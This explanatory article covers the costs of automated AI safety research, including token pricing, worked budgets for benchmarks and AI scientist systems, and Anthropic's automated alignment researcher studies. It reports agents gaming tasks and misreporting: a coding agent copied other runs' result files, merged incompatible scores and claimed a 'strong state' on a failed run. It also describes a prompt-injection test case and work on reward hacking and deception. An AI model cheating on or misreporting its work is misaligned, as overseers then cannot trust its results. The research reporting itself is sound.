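# Inference budgets for automated AI safety research, auditing agents and model-written evaluations

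## What does automated safety research spend money on?

AI safety research studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm, including harm their developers never intended. In automated AI safety research, AI models do part of the work. People used to do nearly all of it themselves, including writing code for experiments, reading model outputs and thinking up test questions. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can now do a share of each task. A group that uses them this way pays for inference, which means running a trained model to produce output. A project's inference budget is the money or computing time available for this.

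Much of the work relies on agents, which are language models that work in a loop. The model uses a tool, for instance to run code, reads the result and then produces its next step. An agent can run for days, while a chatbot may answer in seconds.

Some agents run experiments. They edit code, train a small model, measure how it behaves and try again. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* recommends the company's most capable public model for such research loops, including ablations, which remove one part of a system to find out what it contributed.

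An auditing agent investigates another model for hidden or unwanted behaviour, such as a tendency to deceive users. Automated audits often use separate models as auditor, target and judge. The auditor runs the test, the target is the model being tested, and the judge scores the transcript afterwards.

A model-written evaluation tests a model's behaviour using questions or scenarios written by a language model. It may be a list of multiple-choice questions or a set of simulated situations, such as one with a customer, a shop and a set of tools.

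### How providers charge

Providers charge for model use by the token. A token can be a word, a number or a punctuation mark, according to DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*. Anthropic's *Pricing* estimates that a token averages about three quarters of a word in English. A research paper PDF can come to about 125,000 tokens.

Input tokens cover everything that goes into the model: instructions, documents, the conversation so far and tool results. Output tokens are what the model writes, including any reasoning before its answer. Output costs more because generating it takes more computation, as Kimi (2026) explains to customers of its K3 model. Output tokens commonly cost five times as much as input tokens.

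An agent's input accumulates quickly. The model keeps nothing between requests, so the software around it has to resend the whole history at every step. If each of *n* steps adds *a* tokens, the model processes *a* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 input tokens in total. Twenty steps of 2,500 tokens leave a history of only 50,000 tokens, but the bill covers 525,000 input tokens.

Caching removes most of that expense. The provider stores text the model has already processed and charges much less when a later request repeats it. In autumn 2026 Anthropic charged $4 per million tokens for ordinary input to Claude Opus 5.5, $5 for writing text to a cache that lasts five minutes, and $0.20 for reading it back. An agent that needs that 125,000-token paper in view for 20 steps would spend $10 on the paper alone without caching. With caching, it would spend $1.10, with the first step costing about 63 cents and each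 of the other 19 costing 2.5 cents.

Caching saves less when an agent waits a long time between model calls. If an agent waits half an hour for a training run, the five-minute cache expires and it must pay to fill the cache again. A one-hour cache is available, but writing to it costs twice the ordinary input price.

Anthropic also takes 50% off batches of requests that can wait, which suits bulk jobs such as drafting test questions or scoring finished transcripts. Batching works poorly for agents because each request depends on the result of the one before, and Anthropic does not offer the discount on its hosted agent service. The fast mode of Claude Fable 5.2 costs double the standard rate.

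### The full cost of a project

Token charges are only part of what a project costs. The whole can be written as:

Total cost = (uncached input tokens × input price) + (cached input tokens × cached price) + (output tokens × output price) + experiment compute + (human hours × wage)

OpenAI calculates its bills from the same three token categories. Small extra charges belong with them, such as the fee for writing to a cache or the $10 per thousand web searches that both Anthropic and OpenAI charge.

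Experiment compute is the hardware time that an agent's experiments use, separate from the agent's own inference. It can cost almost nothing. Anthropic charges 5 cents an hour for a container, an isolated workspace where a model can run code, and the first 1,550 hours each month are free. Training costs more. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists a price of $25 per million training tokens for fine-tuning GPT-4.1, an older model, and only existing customers can use the fine-tuning service. Groups that train models on their own or rented machines pay for the machines' time instead.

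People spend time designing the project, setting up the agents and checking the results. The time spent checking, called the review burden, is easy to underrate beside token prices. In an example from Anthropic, a one-hour coding session with Claude Opus 5 that uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens costs about 71 cents, including 8 cents for the session's running time. If 40,000 of the input tokens come from a cache, the cost falls to about 53 cents. At a wage of $60 an hour, one minute of a reviewer's time costs a dollar, which is more than the whole session.

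Published figures often include only token charges, most likely because these are the easiest to record. Providers return a token count with every response, so a few lines of code can add up the bill. There is no invoice for a graduate student's time, and a laboratory that owns its hardware may never calculate one experiment's share of the cost. Wages also differ so much between countries that a dollar figure for human time means little outside the group that paid it. Reporting hours instead would avoid this problem.

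### A worked example

*Risky-Bench* (Zheng, Luo et al., 2026) tests how often agents that order food, book services in shops and arrange travel can be led into unsafe behaviour. It is a model-written evaluation, in which GPT-4.1 added a risk to each of a set of ordinary tasks from an existing simulation. In one task, a customer with a mango allergy wants a birthday cake, and the listing for a mango cake contains a planted instruction to ignore the allergy. One person screened the candidate tasks and another audited the selection. Between 80% and 90% of the candidates passed, and the final set has 750 tasks.

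The team then ran seven agents through the tasks. GPT-4.1 played the customer and judged whether the agent had broken the safety rule. The attacks succeeded on 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the agent.

Zheng and colleagues estimate about 1,000 runs, 100 million input tokens and 50 million output tokens for each of the seven agents. They used no hardware of their own, so experiment compute was zero. They put the total cost at about $1,500, but multiplying their token counts by the prices in their table gives a different result.

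| Agent | Listed price per million tokens (input / output) | Reported cost | Tokens × listed price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | $0.50 / $3.00 | $250 | $200.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | $1.75 / $14.00 | $400 | $875.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $3.00 / $15.00 | $500 | $1,050.00 |
| Qwen-Plus | $0.40 / $1.20 | $100 | $100.00 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | $0.28 / $0.42 | $50 | $49.00 |
| Kimi K2 | $0.14 / $2.30 | $150 | $129.00 |
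| Doubao Seed 1.8 | $0.11 / $0.29 | $50 | $25.50 |
| Total | | $1,500 | $2,428.50 |

The recomputed total is 62% higher than the reported one, and the whole excess comes from GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which both have the wrong price in the table. OpenAI's *GPT-4.1* model page lists $2 for input and $8 for output. The table has $1.75 and $14, which match the launch price that the news site TestingCatalog (2025) reported for a later model, GPT-5.2. Anthropic charges $1 for input and $5 for output for Haiku 4.5, a third of the prices in the table. The input price for Kimi K2 is also wrong. Kimi's *Product Pricing* lists $0.60 for uncached input, and the table's $0.14 is close to the cached rate of $0.15.

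At the providers' prices, those three rows come to $600 for GPT-4.1, $350 for Haiku and $185 for Kimi K2. That brings the total to about $1,510, almost exactly what the paper reports, so the headline figure is probably right for the token counts given, even though it can't be derived from the prices printed beside it. Some of the agreement is luck, because the reported cost is $200 too low for GPT-4.1 and $150 too high for Haiku, and these errors largely cancel out. Single rows from the table are therefore a poor basis for planning a project.

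The token counts are rough because the estimate uses the same two figures for every agent, although GPT-4.1 has no reasoning mode, Gemini 3 Flash and Doubao reason by default, and reasoning counts as output. The estimate of 7,000 runs also looks low. It allows 1,000 per agent, which covers the 750 tasks and a 250-task test of a simple defence. But Zheng and colleagues also compared four of the agents with and without reasoning, and repeated the food-delivery tasks with Claude Opus 4.6 as the customer. If each comparison used the full set of tasks, the seven agents did nearly 12,000 runs in total.

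The $1,500 estimate covers the agents under test but omits the GPT-4.1 calls used to write the tasks, simulate the customer in every conversation and judge the transcripts. It also omits human labour. Annotators spent about 45 hours labelling some 1,750 transcripts, a third of the main experiment's 5,250. At $33 an hour, that work would cost about as much as the whole estimate. According to the paper, two people also checked every verdict from the judge, which at the same pace would take about 135 hours for the main experiment. Screening the tasks took further time.

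This kind of carelessness is common, and the paper is more open than most because it reports its token counts. Without them, nobody could have found the wrong prices. A dollar total alone gives an order of magnitude at best, and it usually covers only token charges.

### What models cost in late 2026

List prices now differ widely. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, a frontier model (one of the most capable available). That is a fifth less than it charges for the previous version. OpenAI charges the same as Anthropic for its frontier model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and a quarter as much for its mid-sized GPT-6.2 Sol. Kimi K3 is open-weight, meaning that its developer publishes the trained model for others to run on their own machines, but most users will still pay someone to host it. The last two columns below apply these prices to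 the token counts for one Risky-Bench agent.

| Model and date of price | Input | Cached input | Output | 100M input + 50M output, no caching | Same, with 80% of input cached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 | $2,800 | $2,176 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (November 2026) | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 | $700 | $548 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | $3.00 | $0.30 | $15.00 | $1,050 | $834 |

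*Prices are per million tokens. The totals cover model calls only and leave out fees for writing to the cache.*

Open-weight models are not always cheap. Kimi K3, for example, costs 50% more than GPT-6.2 Sol. DeepSeek's V4 Pro is cheaper, at $1.32 for input and $3.96 for output during peak hours, and half that at other times under a scheme that DeepSeek (2026) introduced on 16 August. The same job would cost $330 at peak and $165 off-peak, about a seventeenth of the price on Claude Fable 5.2. Caching makes only a modest difference in these examples because output accounts for most of the bill. It matters far more for an agent that reads long files and writes little.

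These comparisons hold the number of tokens fixed, but in real projects it varies. One model may need twice as many steps as another for the same task, or may fail at it.

### When compute can stand in for researcher time

Suppose a researcher working alone would need *H*₀ hours for a project, and would need *H*₁ hours to set up and check the same project if models did the rest. With *w* as the hourly wage, paying for models saves money when

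model calls + added experiment compute < (*H*₀ − *H*₁) × *w*

provided that the results are equally good. Cheaper tokens lower the left side. The right side depends on how much human time the models really free up, and that varies a great deal even within one project.

In Risky-Bench, the clearest saving in human time came from simulating the customer. People playing that part in the 5,250 main conversations would have needed more than 430 hours, at five minutes per conversation. The automated judge saved much less time because people reviewed its verdicts, though they changed fewer than 5% of them. A team willing to trust the judge after checking a sample could have avoided most of that review.

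Safety research also includes work that can't be checked against a rule, such as deciding whether an experiment supports the conclusion an agent drew from it. An expert may need longer to judge this than the agent took to run the experiment. If checking the work takes as long as doing it would have, *H*₁ equals *H*₀ and the models save nothing, even if tokens are free.

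## What have general AI scientist systems cost per project?

An AI scientist system is an agent, or a team of agents, that takes a research project from idea to written paper. The systems below work on machine learning, biology and materials. None was built for AI safety, but they show what a whole project costs when models do nearly every step. Reported costs range from about $2 to $200 per project, partly because the figures cover different things.

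### Sakana's AI Scientist

The best-known cost figure is $15 a paper, from *The AI Scientist* (2024), which introduced a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI. Model calls for coding and writing made up most of that cost. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account of the system and of a second version.

The 2024 version needs a person to write a template, a short program that trains a small model and plots the results. The system then works through five steps.

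1. **Idea.** The model receives the template and all the ideas it has already proposed. It writes a new idea with a plan for testing it.
2. **Literature search.** The model runs up to ten rounds of queries on Semantic Scholar, a database of papers, and discards ideas too close to existing work.
3. **Experiments.** A coding assistant called Aider edits the template and runs up to five experiments. If one crashes, Aider gets the code and the error message and tries again, up to four times.
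4. **Paper.** Aider fills in a conference template section by section. The system runs up to 20 more searches for citations and fixes formatting errors.
5. **Automated review.** A model writes five reviews under the guidelines of a leading conference, and another call merges them into a verdict.

Coding and writing probably cost the most because they involve many repeated calls, each of which includes the code or the draft. The edits are small. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) gave the system a template of 6,260 characters. The first round of editing added 529 characters on average, and later rounds added between 21 and 118.

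Yamada and colleagues ran the 2024 version with four models on three topics, with each run starting from about 50 ideas. The table gives totals across the three topics.

| Model | Ideas | Finished papers | Reported cost | Cost per finished paper | Best review score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 154 | 81 | $750 | $9.26 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 154 | 43 | $900 | $20.93 | 3 |
| DeepSeek Coder | 154 | 79 | $30 | $0.38 | 4 |
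| Llama 3.1 405B | 154 | 66 | $360 | $5.45 | 2 |

*The automated reviewer gave the scores, on a scale where 5 means "borderline accept".*

"Finished" means only that the file compiled. GPT-4o's cost per paper was high largely because it had trouble with LaTeX, the formatting language, and left most of its papers incomplete.

The dollar figures can't include experiment compute. Each run also took about 12 hours on eight H100s, which are high-end chips (GPUs) for training and running models, and renting those 96 GPU-hours would cost far more than the $10 figure for a DeepSeek run. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the hardware would add about $190 per run, or about $7 per Claude paper.

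### Agent Laboratory and Kosmos

*Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports a cost of $2.33 per paper with GPT-4o and an 84% saving on earlier methods, which matches a fall from $15. The system does less, though, because a person supplies the research idea. Agents playing a PhD student, a postdoc and engineers then review the literature, plan and run the experiments, and write the report. Human reviewers gave the papers 3.8 out of 10 on average, while an automated reviewer gave them 6.1, so comparing systems by cost and automated score would make these papers look like much better value than people judged them to be.

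Kosmos, from Edison Scientific, analyses a dataset that the customer supplies. A run lasts up to 12 hours and produces three or four reports. It involves about 200 shorter agent runs, which together read an average of 1,500 papers and execute an average of 42,000 lines of code.

Kosmos launched in November 2025 at $200 a run. Rodriques and Hinks (2025), in *Kosmos*, called that price "heavily discounted", so a run may cost the company quite a different amount. Edison Scientific's *Get Edison* page later offered 650 credits a month for $200, which lowered the price of a 200-credit run to about $62. The company ended that offer in May 2026, when Rodriques (2026), in *Building AI-Native Biopharma*, opened a rebuilt Kosmos to applicants. The original version stayed on Edison Scientific's *Agents* page at 200 credits a run.

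In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked scientists to check 102 statements from three of the system's reports, and the scientists confirmed 79.4% of them. They confirmed 85.5% of the statements from data analysis and 82.1% of those from the literature, but only 57.9% of those that combined the two into an interpretation, which is presumably what most customers want.

Edison's claim that a run does six months of work should be treated with caution. It is the average of estimates from seven scientists who used the system. A second estimate, of 4.1 months, allows 15 minutes for each of 1,500 papers and two hours for each of 166 analyses, or about 707 hours in total. At $60 an hour, that labour would cost about $42,000, compared with $200 for the run. But this method counts two hours saved even when an analysis leads nowhere, and a person with the same question would be unlikely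 to read that many papers.

Three runs that reproduced findings scientists had already made are better evidence. Each finding originally took about four months, though Rodriques and Hinks concede that the scientists may not have spent all that time on it. They also say that Kosmos often chases irrelevant patterns and their team often runs it several times on one question. Three runs would have cost $600 at the launch price.

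### When experiments cost more than model calls

*AppliedScientist* (September 2026) describes a system that revises existing papers in response to automated reviews. Five rounds cost about $65 per paper, plus nine hours on one GPU. Most of the money went on model calls while the agent ran experiments and edited the paper, and the reviews cost little. Testing the system on 30 papers cost about $2,000 and used 270 GPU-hours, and the budget was the main limit on the size of the test. In the first six papers listed, the system fixed 32 of 41 weaknesses in execution but only 1 of 8 in the underlying idea.

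When experiments need more computing, running them can cost more than the model calls. The agents in *MatHarness* (November 2026) studied materials with quantum-mechanical simulations that took about 970 GPU-hours over five days. The model calls cost far less than the simulations, but the team kept no central count of tokens and could only estimate the total from the price of single calls.

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (August 2026) describes an agent that spent about ten weeks designing neural networks. The project used about 2,400 GPU-hours and, by a rough estimate, tens of millions of tokens. A person also supervised the agent for one to two hours a day during active periods.

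At illustrative prices, 50 million uncached input tokens would cost $400 on Claude Fable 5.2, and 2,400 GPU-hours would cost $4,800 at $2 an hour. Fifty days of oversight, averaging one to two hours a day at $60 an hour, would cost $3,000 to $6,000. The paper does not claim that the agent was cheaper than a human researcher.

When experiments take little compute, the agent's own reading uses most of the tokens. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (May 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly rewrote a program in which other models devise strategies for simulated social dilemmas. Each round of its work took 50,000 to 100,000 tokens of context, while testing a version of the program took 5,000 to 10,000.

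Token counts also stay useful longer than dollar figures. *AI Scientists for Building Virtual-Cell Models* (2025) gives rough counts of 80,000 input and 400,000 output tokens for a complex project, with half of the output used to generate research ideas. It gives no dollar cost because that depends on the model, the service tier and the date. At late 2026 prices, those tokens would cost $16.64 on Claude Fable 5.2 or $4.16 on GPT-6.2 Sol, excluding the cost of training the cell models.

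### ResearchGym: how often does a $10 project succeed?

These cost figures are not much use without a success rate. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) measured success rates on five research tasks, each based on a paper that had won recognition at a major AI conference in 2025. Each task kept the paper's datasets, scoring scripts and older methods used for comparison, but left out the paper's own new method. An agent had to invent a method that beat the strongest older one, called the baseline. The five tasks contain 39 sub-tasks, mostly different datasets or settings, and each task has one main sub-task.

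An agent running GPT-5 tried each task three times. Each run had 12 hours, one GPU and $10 for model calls. The agent could search the web, but the team blocked 160 addresses related to the papers.

| Task | Baseline | Paper's own method | Agent's best run | Agent's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning new categories without forgetting old ones (accuracy, %) | 86.75 | 88.01 | 80.42 | 30.75 |
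| Splitting materials-science text into tokens (F1 score) | 84.40 | 85.35 | 41.85 | 13.95 |
| Matching images to text (recall, %) | 60.65 | 63.35 | 58.95 | 37.42 |
| Explaining predictions from time series (CPD score) | 0.448 | 0.463 | 0.589 | 0.329 |
| Reusing experience in reinforcement learning (return) | 3,395 | 4,102 | 1,407 | 580 |

*One measure per task, for the main sub-task. Higher is better.*

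The agent beat the baseline in one run out of 15 and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. The successful run, on time series, also beat the original paper's method on the measure shown. But the task has a second measure. The agent scored 31% above the baseline on one and 8% below it on the other, and the reported gain of 11.5% is the average of the two.

About 40 million input tokens and 0.4 million output tokens cost $10 in total. The input therefore cost at most about 25 cents per million tokens, so most of it was probably cached.

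Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the best run on each task another $10 and 12 hours, but the larger budget did not help. Most of the extra time went on retries, and progress usually levelled off after about nine hours. The agent seems to have had more trouble carrying out ideas than finding them. Even when told the main idea of the missing method, it failed to beat any baseline. In the reinforcement-learning task, it planned the method correctly, but its data generator never produced any data.

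Commercial coding agents had similar trouble when given $20 and 24 hours. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 completed 43% of sub-tasks, and Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex completed 63%.

The logs show several ways in which runs went wrong:

- **Poor monitoring.** Claude Code checked one training log at least six times over eight hours. The file never changed, because training had crashed, but the agent put this down to delayed output and kept waiting.
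- **Settling too early.** More than 20 runs on the forgetting task all combined the same two known techniques under different names.
- **Overconfidence.** One agent wrote that its system was in a "strong state" when its average return was about 17, against a baseline of 3,395.
- **Experiments that can't be compared.** Agents often changed several things at once, so they could not tell which change had mattered.
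- **Trouble with parallel work.** Given a tool for running jobs side by side, one agent cancelled three jobs after 52 minutes because their logs were empty.
- **Long histories.** As the context filled up, agents made more wrong tool calls and lost track of what they had tried.
- **Cheating.** During early testing, Claude Code copied files of results from other agents' runs. In another case it combined the best scores from two incompatible versions of a model.

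Of these failures, a crashed job that nobody notices uses up GPU time but few tokens, while endless debugging uses up both. All the models in the study date from 2025, and today's models would probably succeed more often.

### Cost per valid result

The average cost of a valid result is the cost per run divided by the share of runs that produce one. In ResearchGym, each run cost at most $10 in model calls. The agent produced a valid score on the main sub-task in 12 of 15 runs, so a valid score cost up to $12.50. It beat the baseline in one of the 15 runs, so an improvement cost up to $150. Twelve hours of GPU time at $2 an hour would add $24 to every run and raise the cost of an improvement to up to $510.

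One success in 15 runs is a weak basis for planning. If the runs were independent, a standard 95% confidence interval for the success rate would range from about 0.2% to 32%, so the model calls needed for one improvement could cost from about $31 to $5,900.

A fuller formula includes the human work:

Cost per valid result = (runs started × cost per run + development cost + human hours × wage) / valid results

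Beel and colleagues ran Sakana's first system with GPT-4o and paid OpenAI $42 for 12 ideas. Five ideas failed because of coding errors, and the other seven became papers, at a cost of $6 per paper. Four of the papers contained wrong or invented numbers, so the cost was $14 for each of the three that didn't.

The human work took 30 hours: five to install the system, 15 to write the template, and ten to think of starting ideas, check the output and refine the results. At $60 an hour, this adds $1,800 and raises the cost of each of the three papers to $614. An undergraduate did most of the work, but even at $15 an hour each paper would cost $164. A second batch with the same template would need only the last ten hours of work, so each paper would cost $214 at $60 an hour.

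Beel and colleagues estimate that an undergraduate would need 20 to 40 hours to write a similar paper unaided, and an experienced researcher 10 to 20. They allow 3.5 hours of human time per paper with the system, and conclude that it works 3 to 11 times faster than a person. If only the three papers count and installation is included, the human time rises to ten hours per paper. The system is then two to four times faster than the student, and one to two times as fast as the researcher. Even these figures are generous, because Beel and colleagues thought reputable conferences would probably reject all seven papers.

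Discarded attempts are easy to overlook when working out what a paper cost. Yamada and colleagues used the second version of Sakana's system, which writes its own code and tests many variants of each experiment, to produce three papers for a workshop at ICLR, a major AI conference. People chose the most promising work at each stage, from the system's 161 ideas, 30 attempts at experiments and 37 write-ups. One of the three papers scored high enough for acceptance at the workshop, which accepts about 70% of submissions, and the team withdrew it as planned.

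The team argues that this filtering only saved money, because the system would have produced the same papers anyway, among many others. The text would have been the same, but somebody would still have had to find the good paper among the others. Three of the authors list reading and checking many generated papers among their contributions. The system's automated reviewer could not have replaced them, since it accepted 52% of the 2025 conference papers that human reviewers had rejected.

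The Sakana team spent time building the system and choosing a model for each step, then published the code. A group that downloads it avoids most of the development cost, though it may still have to adapt the system to its own problem, as Beel and colleagues did with their template.

### Should a research claim include its budget?

Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues argue in their August 2026 survey, *Autonomous Research Agents*, that an agent's cost should be reported alongside its score. An agent that makes ten times as many model calls as its rival may score higher only because of the extra calls. Without both agents' budgets, a reader can't tell whether the method or the extra spending produced the gain.

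They add that the software around the model can hide a lot of spending, because retries, tool calls and the choice of judge affect the cost as well as the score. In one study they cite, four systems that used small models to fix software problems differed about ninefold in energy use, yet all solved almost none of the problems.

The survey also examined disclosures for 24 research systems. Code was available for 83% of them, but the random seeds or execution records needed to repeat a run were available for only 38%. About 67% had reports of how many attempts were made and how they were chosen among, which is needed to calculate a success rate. The 67% figure is rough because a second person who checked ten systems agreed with the original classification only 60% of the time.

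The only budget the survey's checklist for authors covers is the one for tuning the baseline, not the total. A useful entry for the total would include the number of runs started, token counts by model, GPU-hours and human hours. Most of these figures are easy to record during a project but hard to reconstruct afterwards, as the estimates in *MatHarness* and the ten-week study show.

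## What did automated alignment researchers cost, and what did they achieve?

The AI scientist systems above worked on general scientific problems. In 2026 Anthropic published two studies of agents that worked on alignment, the part of AI safety that tries to make models behave as their developers intend. Anthropic calls such an agent an automated alignment researcher (AAR). Both studies used outcome-gradable tasks, meaning software could score each attempt. Many alignment problems can't be scored this way, so the results apply to only part of the field.

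### April: learning from a weak teacher

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers study this problem on a small scale by having a weak model teach a stronger one. The standard experiment, which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes, involves training three models:

1. A small model learns from correct answers and becomes the weak teacher.
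2. A large model, the student, learns from the teacher's answers, mistakes included.
3. Another copy of the large model learns from the correct answers, and its score sets the ceiling.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance between teacher and ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of answers right and the ceiling is 80%. A student that gets 70% right has a PGR of 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

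The measure comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). In its experiments, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap when predicting which of two chat replies a person would prefer.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents work on a similar chat task. The teacher had half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the student had four billion. Because the models were so small, each training run took less than two hours. The agents worked in separate workspaces but shared their findings on a forum and could copy each other's code. They never received the correct answers, but they could send predictions as often as they liked to a server that returned a PGR.

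Two of the human researchers had already spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 hours of combined work. In the example above, the student would get 64.6% of answers right at a PGR of 0.23 and 79.4% at 0.97.

### What the April figure includes

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives a cost of about $18,000 in "tokens and model training expenses", or $22 per agent-hour. Unlike most published figures, this one includes experiment compute. It covers only the nine agents that reached 0.97, not the second team of nine that Wen and colleagues ran for comparison or their many development runs.

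The figure also leaves out human time. The researchers put "substantial effort" into building datasets that the agents could not easily game, but don't say how many hours this took. In the August study, Anthropic paid outside researchers $150 an hour. At that rate, 120 hours of preparation would cost as much as the agents' whole run.

If both human researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent 112 hours on the baseline, which would cost roughly $16,800 at the same rate. The agents therefore cost about as much as the researchers, but ran for seven times as many hours and got a much better result.

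The comparison favours the agents in two ways. They started from working code for the methods the researchers had tuned. They could also test ideas against the final score without limit, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made the test data more like practice data. Part of the 0.97 probably reflects methods that happened to suit the test questions.

### Did the April methods work elsewhere?

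One of the agents' simpler methods, with a PGR of 0.68, trained the student first on the half of the examples where the teacher was most confident, then on all of them at a lower learning rate. One of the more elaborate methods scored 0.93. It trained 16 versions of the student and combined their predictions, which would be expensive with a large model.

The researchers tried two of the best methods on two new tasks, judging whether answers to maths problems were right and whether code worked. They allowed the methods' settings to change but not the methods themselves. The best one had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code. Anthropic says the code score was still double the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on code. That method relied on the student's own untrained guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

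One of the methods did not succeed when the researchers applied it to a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's own training systems and a dataset of chat preferences. The method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, partly from which reply the student already prefers, and corrects the labels before training. It gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

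Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78 in the original task, well below the record of 0.97. They suspect they applied it badly. In their test, Sonnet 4 had to choose between two replies immediately, and its preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Letting the model reason first might have given a stronger signal. One trial of one method isn't enough to tell whether the agents' ideas work at scale, but no one has yet shown that anything from the $18,000 run improves a production model.

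### Did it help to assign research directions?

Each of the nine agents in the first team began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as looking at the student's internal workings or giving some training examples more weight than others. The second team of nine received no suggestions and reached almost three times the human baseline, or just under 0.69, compared with 0.97 for the first team.

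The unassigned agents soon settled on a few similar ideas, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The assigned agents kept exploring a wider range. This plausibly explains the gap, but there was only one team of each kind, so luck could account for some of it.

More detailed guidance made the agents perform worse in development runs. When they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps, they did worse because they went straight to full experiments instead of first testing an idea with little compute. They also did much worse when they had to choose from a list of specific ideas written by Claude. Many of those ideas sounded sensible but failed in practice, and testing them used up computing time. Wen and colleagues did not repeat these comparisons at full scale.

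### August: ten alignment failures

The second study covered a wider range of problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten kinds of unwanted behaviour, one at a time. For each behaviour, the team chose a small open-weight model that showed it and three to five benchmarks (standard tests) that measured it.

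A run went through these steps:

1. **Survey.** Four agents read the research on the problem and wrote a shared guide to existing methods. Five AARs then started work in parallel.
2. **Propose.** Each AAR chose a training method and described it in a short paper, before seeing any results.
3. **Approve.** Monitoring models read the code and compared it with the paper. They rejected methods that used test data or that trained the target on answers from a stronger model, including the AAR itself.
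4. **Train.** The AAR trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one H200 GPU.
5. **Score.** A separate program tested the trained model and returned its scores, but never the test questions. The AAR posted the result to a shared leaderboard and began again in a fresh session.

The run ended after 48 hours, or sooner if the scores stopped improving.

The main measure was the safety headroom closed. This resembles PGR, except that the ceiling is a perfect score:

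Headroom closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that improves from 60% to 80% has closed half of its headroom. Chen and colleagues combined results from several benchmarks using the geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. If a method closes 80% of the headroom on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 57% but the geometric mean is 40%. A method scored zero overall if it closed none of the headroom on one or more benchmarks, or if it clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, maths or ability to follow instructions.

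| Behaviour | Methods tried | Headroom closed by best AAR method | Headroom closed by best human idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) | 44 | 96% | 0% |
| Deception | 163 | 82% | 68% |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 151 | 79% | 15% |
| Jailbreaks (giving in to disguised harmful requests) | 152 | 67% | 10% |
| Social bias | 170 | 60% | 0% |
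| Privacy violation | 209 | 57% | none collected |
| Power seeking | 162 | 41% | 23% |
| Hallucination (claims that a source doesn't support) | 200 | 40% | none collected |
| Concealing uncertainty | 188 | 39% | none collected |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) | 221 | 26% | 12% |

*Human ideas appear at their safety score, whether or not they passed the capability check. The counts of methods come from the study's charts and add up to 1,660, while its text gives 1,601.*

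The agents improved the target model in all ten cases, but the size of the improvement varied widely. Sycophancy took the most attempts and improved the least. For deception, Anthropic reports an average of 85% over several runs, so the 82% in the table was not a lucky result.

### Did the improvements hold on other tests?

Chen and colleagues withheld one benchmark per behaviour from the agents. The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on this hidden test for all ten behaviours. For each behaviour, the researchers then chose the leading method with the best hidden-test score for two further checks.

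In one check, they applied the chosen methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the gains remained. In the other, they used Petri, an open-source auditing tool whose judge scores the target's worst behavior from 1 to 10. The trained models did better than the originals in almost every comparison. This is the cleanest test because nobody had used Petri to select the methods.

The variety of benchmarks seems to have been essential. When a team had only one prompt-injection benchmark to improve, its best method closed 71% of the headroom on that benchmark but 2% and −12% on two others, so the training made the model worse on one of them. Three larger teams that each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark had the same problem, even though they proposed 1,188 methods between them. Anyone planning a similar project should probably spend on more benchmarks before paying for more agents.

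Higher benchmark scores also brought diminishing returns in safety. For deception, the untrained model had a Petri score of 7.5, where lower is safer. A method from the middle of the leaderboard reduced this to 5.4, and the winning method reduced it to 5.7. For prompt injection, the untrained model scored 8.7, a method from the middle of the leaderboard reduced this to 2.5, and the winner reduced it to 2.1. These figures come from only four methods for each behaviour.

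The check on general ability was lenient because its tests were short, so only a drop of more than about 11 to 13 points would reliably have failed. The best methods reduced the models' ability to follow instructions in all ten runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and still passed. The winning method for reward hacking, which had the highest safety score of all, also lowered its model's score on grade-school maths by 10 points. The researchers first wrote that the methods preserved general capability, and later changed this to "largely preserving".

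### What an August run cost

Chen and colleagues say that an automated alignment researcher (AAR) costs roughly $4 an hour in model calls, so five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960. A run tried about 160 methods on average, so each method cost about $6 in calls.

The agents also needed GPUs. If each of the five kept one H200 for the whole run, they used 240 GPU-hours. At $2 an hour, this would add $480, though renting an H200 may cost more. The total would be $1,440, or $9 per method.

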